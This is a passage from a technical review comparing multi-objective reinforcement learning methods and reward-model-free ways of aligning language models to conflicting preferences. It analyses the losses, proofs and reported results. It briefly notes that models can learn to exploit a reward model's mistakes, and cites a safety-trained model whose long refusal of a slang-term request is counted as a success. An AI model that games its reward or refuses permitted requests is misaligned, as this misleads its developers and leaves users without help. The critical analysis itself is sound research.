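Chen and colleagues estimate z_w, the embedding of a weight vector w, from a random batch of recorded transitions, so the estimate varies slightly each time. They argue that drawing weight vectors and training only on their exact embeddings would be too narrow. B is inaccurate early in training, which makes H inaccurate too, so the agent could end up training on only a small range of bad embeddings.

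Suppose the delivery robot's recordings cover three roads equally. Each step brings (0.9, 0.1) on the fast road, (0.1, 0.9) on the slow road and (0.5, 0.5) on the third road, and B gives each road its own dimension. For a user with weights (0.6, 0.4), the three roads are worth 0.58, 0.42 and 0.5 per step, so the exact embedding is (0.58, 0.42, 0.5) divided by 3. For any weights, the third entry is the average of the other two, so the exact embeddings all lie on a plane. If a small batch contains no steps on the third road, the estimated embedding has a zero in the third entry, as if that road were worthless. No weight vector produces such an embedding.

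In general, a batch estimate is the exact embedding of an altered reward, in which each state's reward is multiplied by how over-represented that state is in the batch. The alterations shrink as the batch grows. The agent therefore practises on tasks that resemble the user's but aren't confined to d dimensions. In a test on Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world where a submarine trades treasure against time, batch estimates led to more varied behaviour than near-exact embeddings and more relevant behaviour than random vectors.

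### The algorithm and its losses

After a warm-up with random vectors, MORL-FB repeats these steps:

1. Draw a weight vector w uniformly, estimate its embedding from a batch, and rescale the result to a fixed length, the square root of its number of dimensions. Call this z.
2. Run the policy for z and store each state, action, vector reward and next state, along with w.
3. Draw a batch of stored transitions, compute new embeddings for their weights, and update F and B.
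4. Every tenth update, improve the policy and move the slowly changing copies of the networks towards the current ones.

A user's weights go through the same calculation after training, and the agent runs the policy for the resulting z.

Four losses drive the updates. The measure loss is the plain method's own loss, which trains F · B to predict future visits and contains no reward. The Q loss trains F to predict the user's weighted return:

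[ F(s, a, z) · z − ( w · r + γ F̄(s₁, π(s₁, z), z) · z ) ]²

Here s₁ is the next state and F̄ is the slowly changing copy of F. The orthonormality loss keeps the dimensions of B from duplicating one another. For two recorded states s and s′, it is

[ B(s) · B(s′) ]² − ‖B(s)‖² − ‖B(s′)‖²

The policy loss is −F(s, π(s, z), z) · z, so the policy learns to choose actions with high predicted returns.

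As written, the measure loss and the Q loss imply different scales for F · z. If F and B predicted visits perfectly, rescaling z would multiply F · z by the same factor, but the Q loss trains F · z to match the unscaled return. The original forward-backward work has a similar extra loss but avoids this problem by computing its reward from z. The mismatch need not harm behaviour, because multiplying all action values by a common factor doesn't change which action is best. But it means the proof that exact F and B give optimal policies doesn't cover MORL-FB's combined losses.

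### The main comparison

Chen and colleagues repeated each 3-million-step run with five random seeds. The number in each task's name shows how many objectives it has. The two-objective tasks trade forward speed against energy use, Hopper3d adds jump height, and Humanoid5d adds sideways speed and the rotation of each elbow. The baselines were the plain forward-backward method and nine multi-objective methods, including PD-MORL, Q-Pensieve, CAPQL, PG-MORL and GPI-LS, which is based on generalised policy improvement. The table shows achieved utility.

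| Task | MORL-FB | Best rival | Plain forward-backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah2d | 7,690 | 6,850 (Q-Pensieve) | 1,260 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 | 1,920 (GPI-LS) | 290 |
| Hopper3d | 2,360 | 1,820 (Q-Pensieve) | 10 |
| Ant3d | 3,430 | 1,810 (Q-Pensieve) | 10 |
| Humanoid2d | 813 | 451 (Q-Pensieve) | 244 |
| Humanoid5d | 1,110 | 720 (GPI-LS) | 550 |

The deficit on Walker2d is well within the margin of error. MORL-FB also had the largest hypervolume on every task except Hopper3d, where Q-Pensieve led by 1.25 to 1.15, but MORL-FB's lead on Walker2d was tiny. No rival did as well as MORL-FB on more than 40% of the individual weight vectors in any task. MORL-FB was also reasonably fast, taking 31 minutes for 100,000 steps, compared with 3.6 hours for Q-Pensieve and 19 minutes for PD-MORL.

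Some of MORL-FB's lead may come from details other than the algorithm. Its networks had 1,024 units per layer, while CAPQL's had 256. Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026) report in *Momba* that modernising the networks improves multi-objective reinforcement learning. Width alone can't explain the lead, because several of the weakest competing methods also had 1,024 units per layer.

The length of z also matters. In a separate test on Hopper3d, utility was 2,210 with 50 dimensions, 2,360 with 150 and 2,010 with 300. The figure in the main comparison matches the run with 150, although Chen and colleagues list 300 as their setting. With 300, MORL-FB would still have beaten Q-Pensieve on utility, but by much less.

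### New weightings and new objectives

If MORL-FB learns about the environment in general, it should perform better than the other methods on weights it wasn't trained on. Chen and colleagues trained three methods on only a few weight vectors: those that put all the weight on one objective, and the one that weights all objectives equally. They then tested the methods on the full range of weights. The table gives utility after this restricted training, with the figure from the main comparison in brackets.

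| Task | MORL-FB | Q-Pensieve | PD-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper3d | 2,260 (2,360) | 1,720 (1,820) | 1,050 (1,290) |
| Ant3d | 3,110 (3,430) | 490 (1,810) | 1,690 (1,290) |
| Humanoid2d | 819 (813) | 451 (451) | −4 (−5) |

MORL-FB kept at least 90% of its utility on all three tasks, although its hypervolume on Ant3d fell by about a quarter. Q-Pensieve fell sharply on Ant3d, but it barely changed on Hopper3d and didn't change on Humanoid2d. PD-MORL improved on Ant3d. These results only partly support Chen and colleagues' statement that both rival methods declined notably. MORL-FB was clearly the best of the three under restricted training, but the evidence that it loses less performance than the other two comes mostly from one task.

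They also tested how each method did on the weightings it served worst, by drawing 500 weight vectors and averaging the lowest tenth of the weighted returns. MORL-FB scored 7,124 on HalfCheetah2d, against 6,276 for Q-Pensieve, and 2,304 on Walker2d, against 1,547 for GPI-LS. But in the main comparison, MORL-FB averaged only 1,870 on Walker2d over all weightings. The average of the lowest tenth can't exceed the overall average, so the 2,304 must come from different runs or scoring. The ranking may still be right, but the two sets of numbers can't be combined.

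The transfer test added objectives after training. The agent learned on a hopping robot with two objectives, forward speed and energy use. Chen and colleagues then added jump height and computed z from the enlarged reward, without retraining. MORL-FB reached a utility of 1,770, three-quarters of what it achieved when it trained on all three objectives. The plain method reached 20. With upward speed as a fourth objective, MORL-FB scored 1,590 and the plain method scored 60.

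A network that takes the two-objective weight vector as input cannot accept a third weight, so this flexibility is a real advantage of using z. The test is fairly easy, though, because a robot that hops already gains height when it moves forward, and the plain method had failed on Hopper3d even without transfer. An agent that follows only the old two objectives would also collect some reward for height, so comparing MORL-FB with it would better show how much MORL-FB's behaviour responds to the new objective.

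### Where the advantage shrinks

The main comparison left out PD-MORL's interpolator, a pretrained component that helps the method match weights to trade-offs, because training it takes three to five times as much data. Chen and colleagues also report results with the interpolator included. MORL-FB still had higher utility and a larger hypervolume on four of the six robots. On Ant3d, PD-MORL had higher utility (3,590 against 3,430), had a marginally larger hypervolume, and did at least as well as MORL-FB on 60% of weight vectors. On Walker2d, MORL-FB had slightly higher utility (2,230 against 2,180), but PD-MORL had a larger hypervolume (5.45 against 4.32) and did at least as well on 56% of weight vectors. MORL-FB's advantage on these two robots is therefore mainly that it needs less data.

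Small discrete tasks leave little room for improvement. On Deep Sea Treasure, where the best possible utility is 6.89, MORL-FB scored 6.43 and the older envelope Q-learning scored 6.53. On the fruit tree task, where the maximum is 5.08, MORL-FB scored 5.01 and envelope Q-learning scored 5.07.

MORL-FB also did worse with a nonlinear score. On HalfCheetah2d, training with smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation reduced utility from 7,690 to 6,330 and hypervolume from 1.24 to 1.00. The drop in utility is unsurprising if utility is still measured as a weighted sum, but hypervolume doesn't depend on the weights. The test provides little evidence about users who judge average returns by the largest shortfall, because MORL-FB applies the formula to each step's reward and adds up the results. A robot that alternates between fast steps and energy-saving ones could score badly at every step and still have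 balanced totals. The formula as printed also rewards the objective that does best instead of penalising the one that does worst, though this may be a misprint.

### How much of the method is reward-free?

MORL-FB isn't strictly reward-free, because the vector reward shapes both its training tasks and its Q loss. Nor does it meet the looser standard of "pseudo reward-free", the label *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* gives the plain method. That standard requires that any rewards used in training carry no information about later tasks, but MORL-FB trains on the objectives it will face. Chen and colleagues claim less than their title may suggest. They use the reward-free training loss as an auxiliary task, meaning an extra task that helps a network learn its main one.

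Their ablations, in which they removed or replaced one part at a time, test that claim. These are the results on Ant3d:

| Version | Utility | Hypervolume (×10¹¹) |
|---|---|---|
| Full MORL-FB | 3,930 | 3.85 |
| Random z instead of batch estimates | 1,450 | 1.25 |
| No measure loss | 1,370 | 2.74 |
| Invented rewards in the Q loss | 1,270 | 1.91 |
| No Q loss | −1,530 | 0.00 |

The full method scored 3,430 on Ant3d in the main comparison and 3,930 here, a difference much smaller than the gaps in this table.

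Removing the Q loss hurt performance the most, and the robot did worse than under the plain method. Utility also fell sharply on Hopper3d and Humanoid2d. Predicting visits and choosing relevant tasks were not enough unless F also learned from the observed rewards. Replacing those rewards with ones generated from z lost most of the benefit. The exact weight of the Q loss mattered little, since settings from 0.25 to 2 gave similar scores.

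The run without the measure loss is the best evidence that reward-free learning helps. Without that loss, the method is close to an ordinary weight-conditioned agent that takes z as input instead of w, and it scored about as well as PD-MORL without its interpolator. Adding the measure loss, which contains no reward, nearly tripled its utility. But removing it also means B learns only from the orthonormality loss, so z may become a poor code for the weights. A cleaner test would drop the measure loss and give the network w directly. Another would replace the measure loss with a different auxiliary task, such as predicting the next state. Running the ablation on more than one robot would also help.

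Choosing z at random reduced utility much more on Humanoid2d than on Hopper3d. On Hopper3d, utility fell from 2,360 to 2,030, and the results varied widely between runs. On Humanoid2d, it fell from 813 to 238, while hypervolume rose slightly from 1.75 to 1.78. This suggests that the agent learned good trade-offs but matched them to the wrong users.

### A reward-free agent on small tasks

The unmodified method can do much better when the environment is small and the agent can try out candidate policies before choosing one. In *From Reward-Free Pretraining to Pareto Fronts*, Azmani, Nowé and Rădulescu (2026) trained an unmodified forward-backward agent on Deep Sea Treasure for a million steps without rewards. They then built a pool of candidate vectors z, mostly from B's outputs at states the agent had visited. For each of 121 weight vectors, they ran the candidates' policies and kept the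 one with the highest weighted return. Averaged across five seeds, the agent recovered 94% to 100% of the Pareto front on three versions of the task, including a mirrored map it hadn't seen in training. For each version, these figures use the better of two ways of building the pool.

On the fruit tree task, the agent recovered 7 of 7, 5 of 5 and 8 of 10 points on the fronts for pairs of objectives chosen after training. These results come from a single seed.

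The agent recovered nearly all the points on a version of Deep Sea Treasure whose front has dents, which shows that it had learned the policies in those dents. Azmani and colleagues also take this as evidence that their search isn't limited to policies that a weighted sum can select. But they chose each candidate by its weighted return, so the search can select a policy in a dent only if every better candidate is missing from the pool or the estimates are wrong. Recovering such a point makes the recorded front more complete, but the user whose weights produced it gets less than the best available.

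These results are compatible with the failures on robots. An agent can cover a small grid thoroughly in a million steps, and testing candidates avoids relying on the formula for z. Azmani and colleagues acknowledge that the approach depends on broad coverage during pretraining and that they haven't tried it on continuous control.

### Being ready for anything or practising what matters

An agent with a limited z has to treat some different rewards as the same. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) shows that, for each z, the policy with the best average performance is the optimal one for the average of all the rewards that share that z. Suppose two requests share a z, the first rewards the robot with 1 per step on the left road, the second rewards it with 1 per step on the right, and 80% of future users will make the first request. The average reward is 0.8 on the left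 and 0.2 on the right, so the robot should turn left, and the other 20% of users get nothing. If the proportions were reversed, it should turn right. Deciding which rewards to merge, and which users to favour when they are merged, requires some assumption about what people will ask for.

Methods described as making no assumption about the reward make one implicitly. The usual practice is to project a reward onto a set of features and run the best policy for the projection. Ollivier proves that this is optimal on average if rewards are white noise, meaning that the reward in each state is independent of the reward in every other. User preferences are rarely like that. A user who wants a robot to move fast values speed in every state where it does, so the reward in one state is highly informative about the reward in others.

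MORL-FB replaces this assumption with a much narrower one, that users will want something close to a weighted sum of the known objectives. The ablation with random z suggests how much this can help on a hard task. The narrower assumption disadvantages users who want something else. The transfer test covers only requests that add to the original objectives, and Chen and colleagues don't report how the agent handles requests unrelated to those objectives.

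More training can't remove the trade-off if z stays short. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* proves that whenever z has fewer dimensions than there are pairs of states and actions, the error in the predicted best return is arbitrarily large for some rewards. The paper also tests a simpler one-step variant, which learns visits only for the policy that collected the data. For a new reward, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted return, assuming that it follows the old policy afterwards. The resulting policy isn't guaranteed to be optimal for every reward, but training was much more stable, and performance on new tasks rose by 24% on average across ten test environments. A similar trade-off appeared in a small maze test in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, where several methods made about the same total error and differed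 mainly in its source, such as inaccurate predictions or a poor summary of the reward.

A designer can train an agent for both weighted objectives and general tasks. Ollivier points out that average performance over a mixture of task types is the weighted average of performance on each type, so an algorithm can train for the mixture by picking a type at random at each step. A team that expects most users to supply weights, and a few to ask for something new, could devote most of its training to weighted objectives and the rest to general tasks. MORL-FB uses general random tasks only during its warm-up, so its experiments don't show how much a steady share of them would reduce performance on weighted objectives.

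## How can a language model be trained on conflicting preferences without a reward model?

Reward-model-free alignment trains a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers, which are often collected separately for each objective. Developers can instead use the comparisons to train one reward model per objective, then use reinforcement learning to raise the weighted sum of the scores. Both methods rely on comparisons because nobody has a formula for how helpful or harmless an answer is. A robot's designers, by contrast, can write down a vector reward because sensors can measure its speed and energy use.

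### How direct preference optimisation works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the goal that reinforcement learning pursues once it has a reward model:

maximise the average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward model's score and π is the language model in training. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of π from before this stage. The second term penalises π for diverging from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

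The best policy for this goal has a known formula:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

It raises the probability of answers with high rewards, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up every possible answer, which is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

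They then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to y₂ as σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. For a pair in which people preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as under the reference model and the rejected answer half as likely. The difference inside σ is 0.1 × ln 40 = 0.37, which implies a 59% chance that a person would prefer the preferred answer over the rejected one. Further training widens the gap, but the gradient shrinks as it does so, because it is proportional to the implied chance of the opposite judgement, here 41%. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this factor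 could make the language model degenerate.

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. Anyone with the trained model π and the reference model π_ref can calculate it for any answer, without a separate reward network. It can represent every reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. That term doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt or the best policy, and a reward model trained on comparisons leaves it undetermined too.

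### What the weights mean with one loss per objective

The simplest way to extend DPO to two objectives is to compute a separate DPO loss from each objective's comparisons and minimise the weighted sum w₁L₁ + w₂L₂. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this DPO loss weighting and uses it as a baseline.

Weighting the losses for different objectives doesn't give the same result as weighting their rewards. Suppose many people compare two answers, and the first answer's reward is 1 higher for helpfulness but 2 lower for safety. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73% prefer the first answer for helpfulness and 12% prefer it for safety. With equal weights on the losses, a flexible enough model minimises the total loss by matching the average of these percentages, about 43%, which corresponds to an implicit reward gap of −0.30. Equal weights on the rewards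 give a gap of −0.5.

The two results are close here, but they diverge as the safety gap grows. If the first answer is worse by 10 on safety, the weighted sum is −4.5, while loss weighting gives only −0.55. The share of people who prefer an answer can't fall below zero, so once almost everyone finds the first answer less safe, widening the gap barely changes the loss-weighting result.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), targets the weighted sum of rewards. It trains a reward model for every objective except one, k, and then trains the language model on the comparisons for k with the loss

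−log σ( (1/wₖ) · [ implicit reward gap − Σ over other objectives j of wⱼ × (reward gap on j) ] )

In the first example, let k be helpfulness. The safety reward model gives a gap of −2, so the expression inside σ is 2 × (implicit gap + 1). This expression must equal 1 to match the helpfulness comparisons, so the implicit gap is −0.5, as it should be. The language model learns to favour the safer answer even though most people in its training data chose the other one.

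Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on safety comparisons relabelled with two existing reward models, so they knew the true rewards. MODPO consistently beat loss weighting and did at least as well as reinforcement learning on the weighted rewards. It also took 4.0 GPU-hours per language model, against 13.8 for reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that loss weighting does worse partly because it learns two objectives at once from noisy data. The difference in what the weights mean may be another reason.

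### When one step helps one objective and hurts another

Training with weighted losses can also lead to gradient conflict, where a step that improves one objective worsens another. Each training step moves opposite to the loss's gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and its two losses have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). With equal weights, the weighted gradient is (−0.5, 0.5), so gradient descent moves in the direction (0.5, −0.5). For a small step, the dot product of this direction with each gradient gives the change in that loss, in units of the step size. Loss 1 rises by 0.5 and loss 2 falls by 1.5, so the weighted loss falls but objective 1 gets worse. A step in the direction (−1, −3) would lower both losses by 1.

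Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one behind MORL-FB, presented a method for finding such steps at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Their method, RACO, combines DPO losses with conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which other researchers developed for networks that learn several tasks. Each step works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient gᵢ of each objective's DPO loss on a batch of comparisons, and form the weighted gradient g₀ = Σ wᵢgᵢ from the user's weights.
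2. Choose correction weights pᵢ, which are non-negative and sum to one, to minimise G · g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G‖, where G = Σ pᵢgᵢ and ‖·‖ means length.
3. Clip the correction weights by lowering any pᵢ that exceeds the user's weight wᵢ to wᵢ. Form the mixture G̃ from the clipped weights.
4. Move against g₀ + c‖g₀‖ · G̃/‖G̃‖.

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the length of the correction relative to the weighted gradient g₀. Without clipping, the procedure is CAGrad with user weights. It picks the step within c‖g₀‖ of g₀ that maximizes the smallest gain across the objectives.

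In the example with c = 0.8, the best correction weights are (1, 0), so the whole correction protects objective 1. It has length 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57 and points along g₁, which changes the gradient from (−0.5, 0.5) to (0.07, 0.5). The table shows the effect of moving against it:

| Step | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 | Change in weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted step | +0.50 | −1.50 | −0.50 |
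| RACO, c = 0.4 | +0.22 | −0.93 | −0.36 |
| RACO, c = 0.8 | −0.07 | −0.37 | −0.22 |

With c = 0.8, both losses fall, but the weighted loss falls less than half as fast as it does with the ordinary step. With c = 0.4, the value Chen and colleagues used for two of their models, loss 1 still rises, though by less than before.

### What clipping does

Clipping is meant to stop the correction from favouring an objective that the user cares little about. In the example, it lowers the correction weights from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), but this has no effect because the mixture still points along g₁ and the last step restores its length. With two objectives, clipping changes the direction only when both correction weights are positive.

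Clipping therefore does not limit the most one-sided corrections. With the same gradients and c = 0.8, if the user gives objective 1 a weight of only 0.05, the best correction weights are still (1, 0), and clipping them to (0.05, 0) again changes nothing. The corrected step lowers loss 2, which has 95% of the weight, by only 1.32, whereas the ordinary step would have lowered it by 4.65.

Chen and colleagues give a small example in which clipping does matter. It has two prompts, the objectives disagree on both, and the user's weights are 0.05 and 0.95. At the start, the correction weights are 0.69 and 0.31, and clipping lowers only the first, to 0.05.

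| | Loss 1 (weight 0.05) | Loss 2 (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary weighted descent, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Correction without clipping, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| RACO, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary weighted descent, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Correction without clipping, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

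After one step, the unclipped correction lowers both losses, as a conflict-averse method should. RACO, which clips the correction, raises loss 1 more than ordinary descent does but makes faster progress on the objective the user cares about. Clipping follows the weights more closely here, but it gives up the improvement in both losses.

### What the convergence theorem leaves open

Chen and colleagues prove that if the losses are smooth and the steps are small enough, every limit point of RACO's training is a critical point of the weighted loss, where the gradient of that loss is zero. They also show that such a point is Pareto-critical, meaning that no direction reduces every loss to first order. This follows from the zero gradient, because a direction that reduced every loss would also reduce their weighted sum.

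Ordinary descent on the weighted loss has the same guarantee. The proof requires only that the correction be at most c times as long as the weighted gradient, so it would also cover a correction in a random direction. The bound on the number of steps increases with c, and at c = 0.8 it is about 2.8 times the bound with no correction. The theorem therefore shows that the correction does not prevent convergence, but it gives no reason to expect a benefit.

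According to a second theorem, when there are two objectives, the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss at each step is at least as large with clipping as without it, and sometimes larger. The theorem compares clipped corrections with unclipped ones, so it doesn't show that RACO is faster than ordinary descent.

The correction can help only by changing the path that training takes, the point it has reached when it stops, or which of many critical points it approaches. The last is impossible in the example with two prompts, because the weighted loss has only one critical point, where loss 1 is 3.00, loss 2 is 0.05 and the weighted loss is 0.20. All three methods move toward that point. After 100 steps, ordinary descent has nearly reached it, while RACO is farther away and therefore has a lower loss on objective 1. Running RACO for longer would remove this difference.

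A language model's loss has many critical points, so the correction could lead to a better one, but there is no proof that it does. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches. The evidence for RACO therefore comes from experiments.

### Results on summaries

Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models with public weights, to summarise Reddit posts. For each pair of summaries, the preferred one for quality was the one people had chosen, and the preferred one for conciseness was the shorter one. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs, the objectives conflicted fully because people had chosen the longer summary.

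An experiment on summaries compared RACO with DPO loss weighting and AMoPO, another method without a reward model. Each method trained a model for each of five weights on quality between 0.2 and 0.8. The models were tested on 2,000 held-out pairs for how strongly they favoured the winning summary over the losing one. RACO had the best frontier for both language models. With unequal weights, the other methods generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both.

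The scoring method limits where that joint improvement can come from. The score for a pair is σ( log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) ). When the objectives disagree, the summary that wins on quality loses on conciseness, so the pair's two scores add up to one and a model can't raise both. It can raise both averages only by doing better on pairs where the shorter summary is also the better one. RACO's advantage on this test therefore means that it learned more from the pairs where the objectives agree, not that it satisfied both objectives better where they disagree.

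A second test avoided this restriction by using summaries that the models wrote themselves. Two existing scoring models rated summaries of 2,000 posts for quality and faithfulness to the original. RACO again had the better frontier, and its advantage was largest when the weights were most unequal.

Clipping helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and made less difference near equal weights. The constant c needed tuning, and Chen and colleagues chose values from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on the model. Loss weighting is the same method without the correction, so the results suggest that the correction helped within a limited amount of training. The results don't show whether the corrected method reached a different critical point or was only at a different stage on the way to the same one. Comparing the weighted losses after much longer training would help settle this.

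### Results on safety

The safety experiment used BeaverTails, a collection of risky prompts with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Chen and colleagues trained both the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B. A reward model then scored the answers for helpfulness, and a cost model scored them for harmlessness. RACO generally offered a better trade-off, although when harmlessness was weighted heavily, its answers were slightly less harmless but much more helpful.

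They also asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to choose between RACO's answers and those of each rival, putting harmlessness first. Each cell gives RACO's win rates against the two rivals, in per cent:

| Weight on helpfulness | Qwen, instruction-tuned | Qwen, base | Gemma, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 and 79 | 58 and 43 | 48 and 46 |
| 0.5 | 51 and 59 | 64 and 49 | 49 and 47 |
| 0.8 | 53 and 66 | 54 and 54 | 55 and 64 |

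On the Gemma base model, RACO won 59% and 71% of comparisons at equal weights, and 70% and 77% at a helpfulness weight of 0.8. All the win rates in the table match fractions of 166, which suggests that each was calculated from no more than about 166 judgements. With 166 independent judgements, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, so the six rates below 50% and several just above it are not clearly different from an even split.

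The judge's priorities also matter, because they differ from those of a user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8. In one published example at that weight, a user plans to break someone's bike brakes. AMoPO's model generates a reply calling it a great plan, while RACO's generates one advising against it and suggesting that the user talk to the person. Almost anyone would prefer RACO's answer. In another example, a user asks for slang terms for adult films. AMoPO's model lists them, while RACO's generates a long refusal with some remarks on film criticism. Chen and colleagues count the refusal as a success because it is safer, but a user who gave helpfulness most of the weight might reasonably disagree.

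### Reward models and training runs

RACO takes the user's weights during training rather than in the finished model, so each weighting needs its own run, as it does for MODPO and loss weighting. MODPO's saving therefore applies per run. At 4.0 GPU-hours each, eleven weightings would take 44 GPU-hours, plus the time to train the reward model once.

*AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) removes both the reward model and the reference model. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each objective, it adds the objective's name and a score to the prompt, then applies a DPO-style loss. The scores for how well an answer follows instructions come from GPT-4o, so the method still depends on another model to score some of its data. The other scores come from people's ratings in an existing dataset.

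AMoPO normally sets the weights itself instead of taking them from the user. For each objective, it draws a number from a bell curve whose mean and variance match those of the model's token probabilities. It then converts the numbers into weights with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides each result by the total. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the weights tend to stay close to equal. For example, draws of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give weights of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37.

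This may explain why adaptive weights made little difference on the smaller models. With adaptive weights, a 14-billion-parameter model won 63.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, compared with 63.6% with fixed equal weights. A 32-billion-parameter model gained more, rising from 65.3% to 69.3%. Liu and colleagues describe the weighting component as replaceable, so a developer can supply a user's weights instead, but covering many users this way again takes many runs.

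*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a reward model for each objective. Its method, MO-ODPO, trains one language model conditioned on the objectives' weights. At each step, it draws a weight vector, writes the weights into the prompt and has the current model produce two answers. The reward models score both answers on every objective, the answer with the higher weighted score becomes the winner, and the language model trains on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

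| Method | Separate reward models | Runs to serve many user weightings |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss weighting | None | One per weighting |
| RACO | None | One per weighting |
| AMoPO | None, but needs scored answers | One per weighting, if users set the weights |
| MODPO | One for every objective except one | One per weighting |
| MO-ODPO | One for every objective | One in total |

None of these five methods avoids reward models while also using one language model for every user's weights. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier method, controllable preference optimisation, that uses a single model and puts the objectives in the prompt, but it needs scores or labels for every objective on every training answer. Datasets for different objectives usually contain different answers, so these labels can be expensive to collect. A reward model removes the need to collect them because it can score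 answers from any source.

In tests with small versions of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, MO-ODPO had a better Pareto frontier than three of the four methods it was compared with, across eleven weightings of the objectives. The fourth method trains a separate model for each objective with online DPO and averages the models' parameters. It scored higher on each single objective but made worse trade-offs between them.

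A single model trained for all weightings can also fail to learn the full range of trade-offs. For helpfulness and harmlessness, drawing mostly extreme weights during training produced a model that was either helpful or harmless and couldn't balance the two. For summaries, drawing mostly balanced weights made all the answers cluster around one trade-off. Developers had to find a suitable distribution of weights for each task, a problem MAESTRO addresses with an adversary. Methods that train a separate model for each weighting avoid this risk but require more training runs.

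### What is lost without a reward model

Training without a reward model is simpler and takes less compute. DPO needs no new answers from the model during training, and it has no separate scoring network whose mistakes the model can learn to exploit. Such exploitation can also distort evaluation. Gupta and colleagues warn that they measured their frontiers with the same reward models that guided training. They therefore had a different language model judge the answers as well, and MO-ODPO still did better than the other methods.

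A language model trained on a fixed set of comparisons gets no feedback on new behaviour. As the model changes, it may start to write answers unlike any that people compared, and the loss does not score those answers. MO-ODPO, by contrast, uses reward models to score new answers at every step. Gupta and colleagues also note that training on fixed comparisons tends to overfit relatively quickly.

In principle, the implicit reward could score new answers instead. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit reward models with explicit ones. Both can start from the same language model and use the same comparisons and loss. They differ only in how they compute the score, which an explicit model does by applying an added layer to the network's internal representation of the answer. Yet implicit reward models tend to generalise worse,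 especially to data unlike their training data.

Razin and colleagues use theory and experiments to support the explanation that implicit reward models rely more than explicit ones on superficial cues from individual tokens. This is plausible because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which makes the implicit reward a sum over the exact words used. Training that favours the refusal "I can't help with that" directly raises the probabilities of those words, but it may not do as much for the same refusal worded differently. This weakness is a reason not to use the implicit reward to judge new answers, but it doesn't by itself show that a language model trained with DPO will write worse answers than one trained with an explicit reward model.

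Separate reward models also make it easier to find out what went wrong, as separate rewards did for the household robot that smashed a vase. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, an engineer can check whether the harmlessness model scored it too highly or whether a high helpfulness score outweighed a correctly low harmlessness score. A RACO model has a single implicit reward that mixes the objectives, so the engineer can't recover the separate scores from it.

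Developers can still fit reward models to the comparisons and use them only for checking. Chen and colleagues similarly scored their safety results with existing reward and cost models. This restores a separate score for each objective on new answers, but the scores are only as reliable as the reward models, and a developer who has to train them must do some of the work that training without a reward model avoids.

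## Does the agent do what its weights ask?

A weight-conditioned policy can learn good behaviours but run them for the wrong users. For example, a delivery robot might learn A = (9, 1) and B = (1, 9) but always run the worse of the two for the weights it receives. The set {A, B} has a hypervolume of 17 and, for weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, an expected utility of 7. Both scores would be the same if the robot always chose correctly, but its achieved utility would rise from 3 to 7.

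Milder versions of this failure occur in practice, for example when MORL-FB was trained on random embeddings for the humanoid. According to *One Model, Many Goals*, language models conditioned on preference weights often lose sensitivity to them because the gradients for different weightings interfere.

### What the standard scores miss

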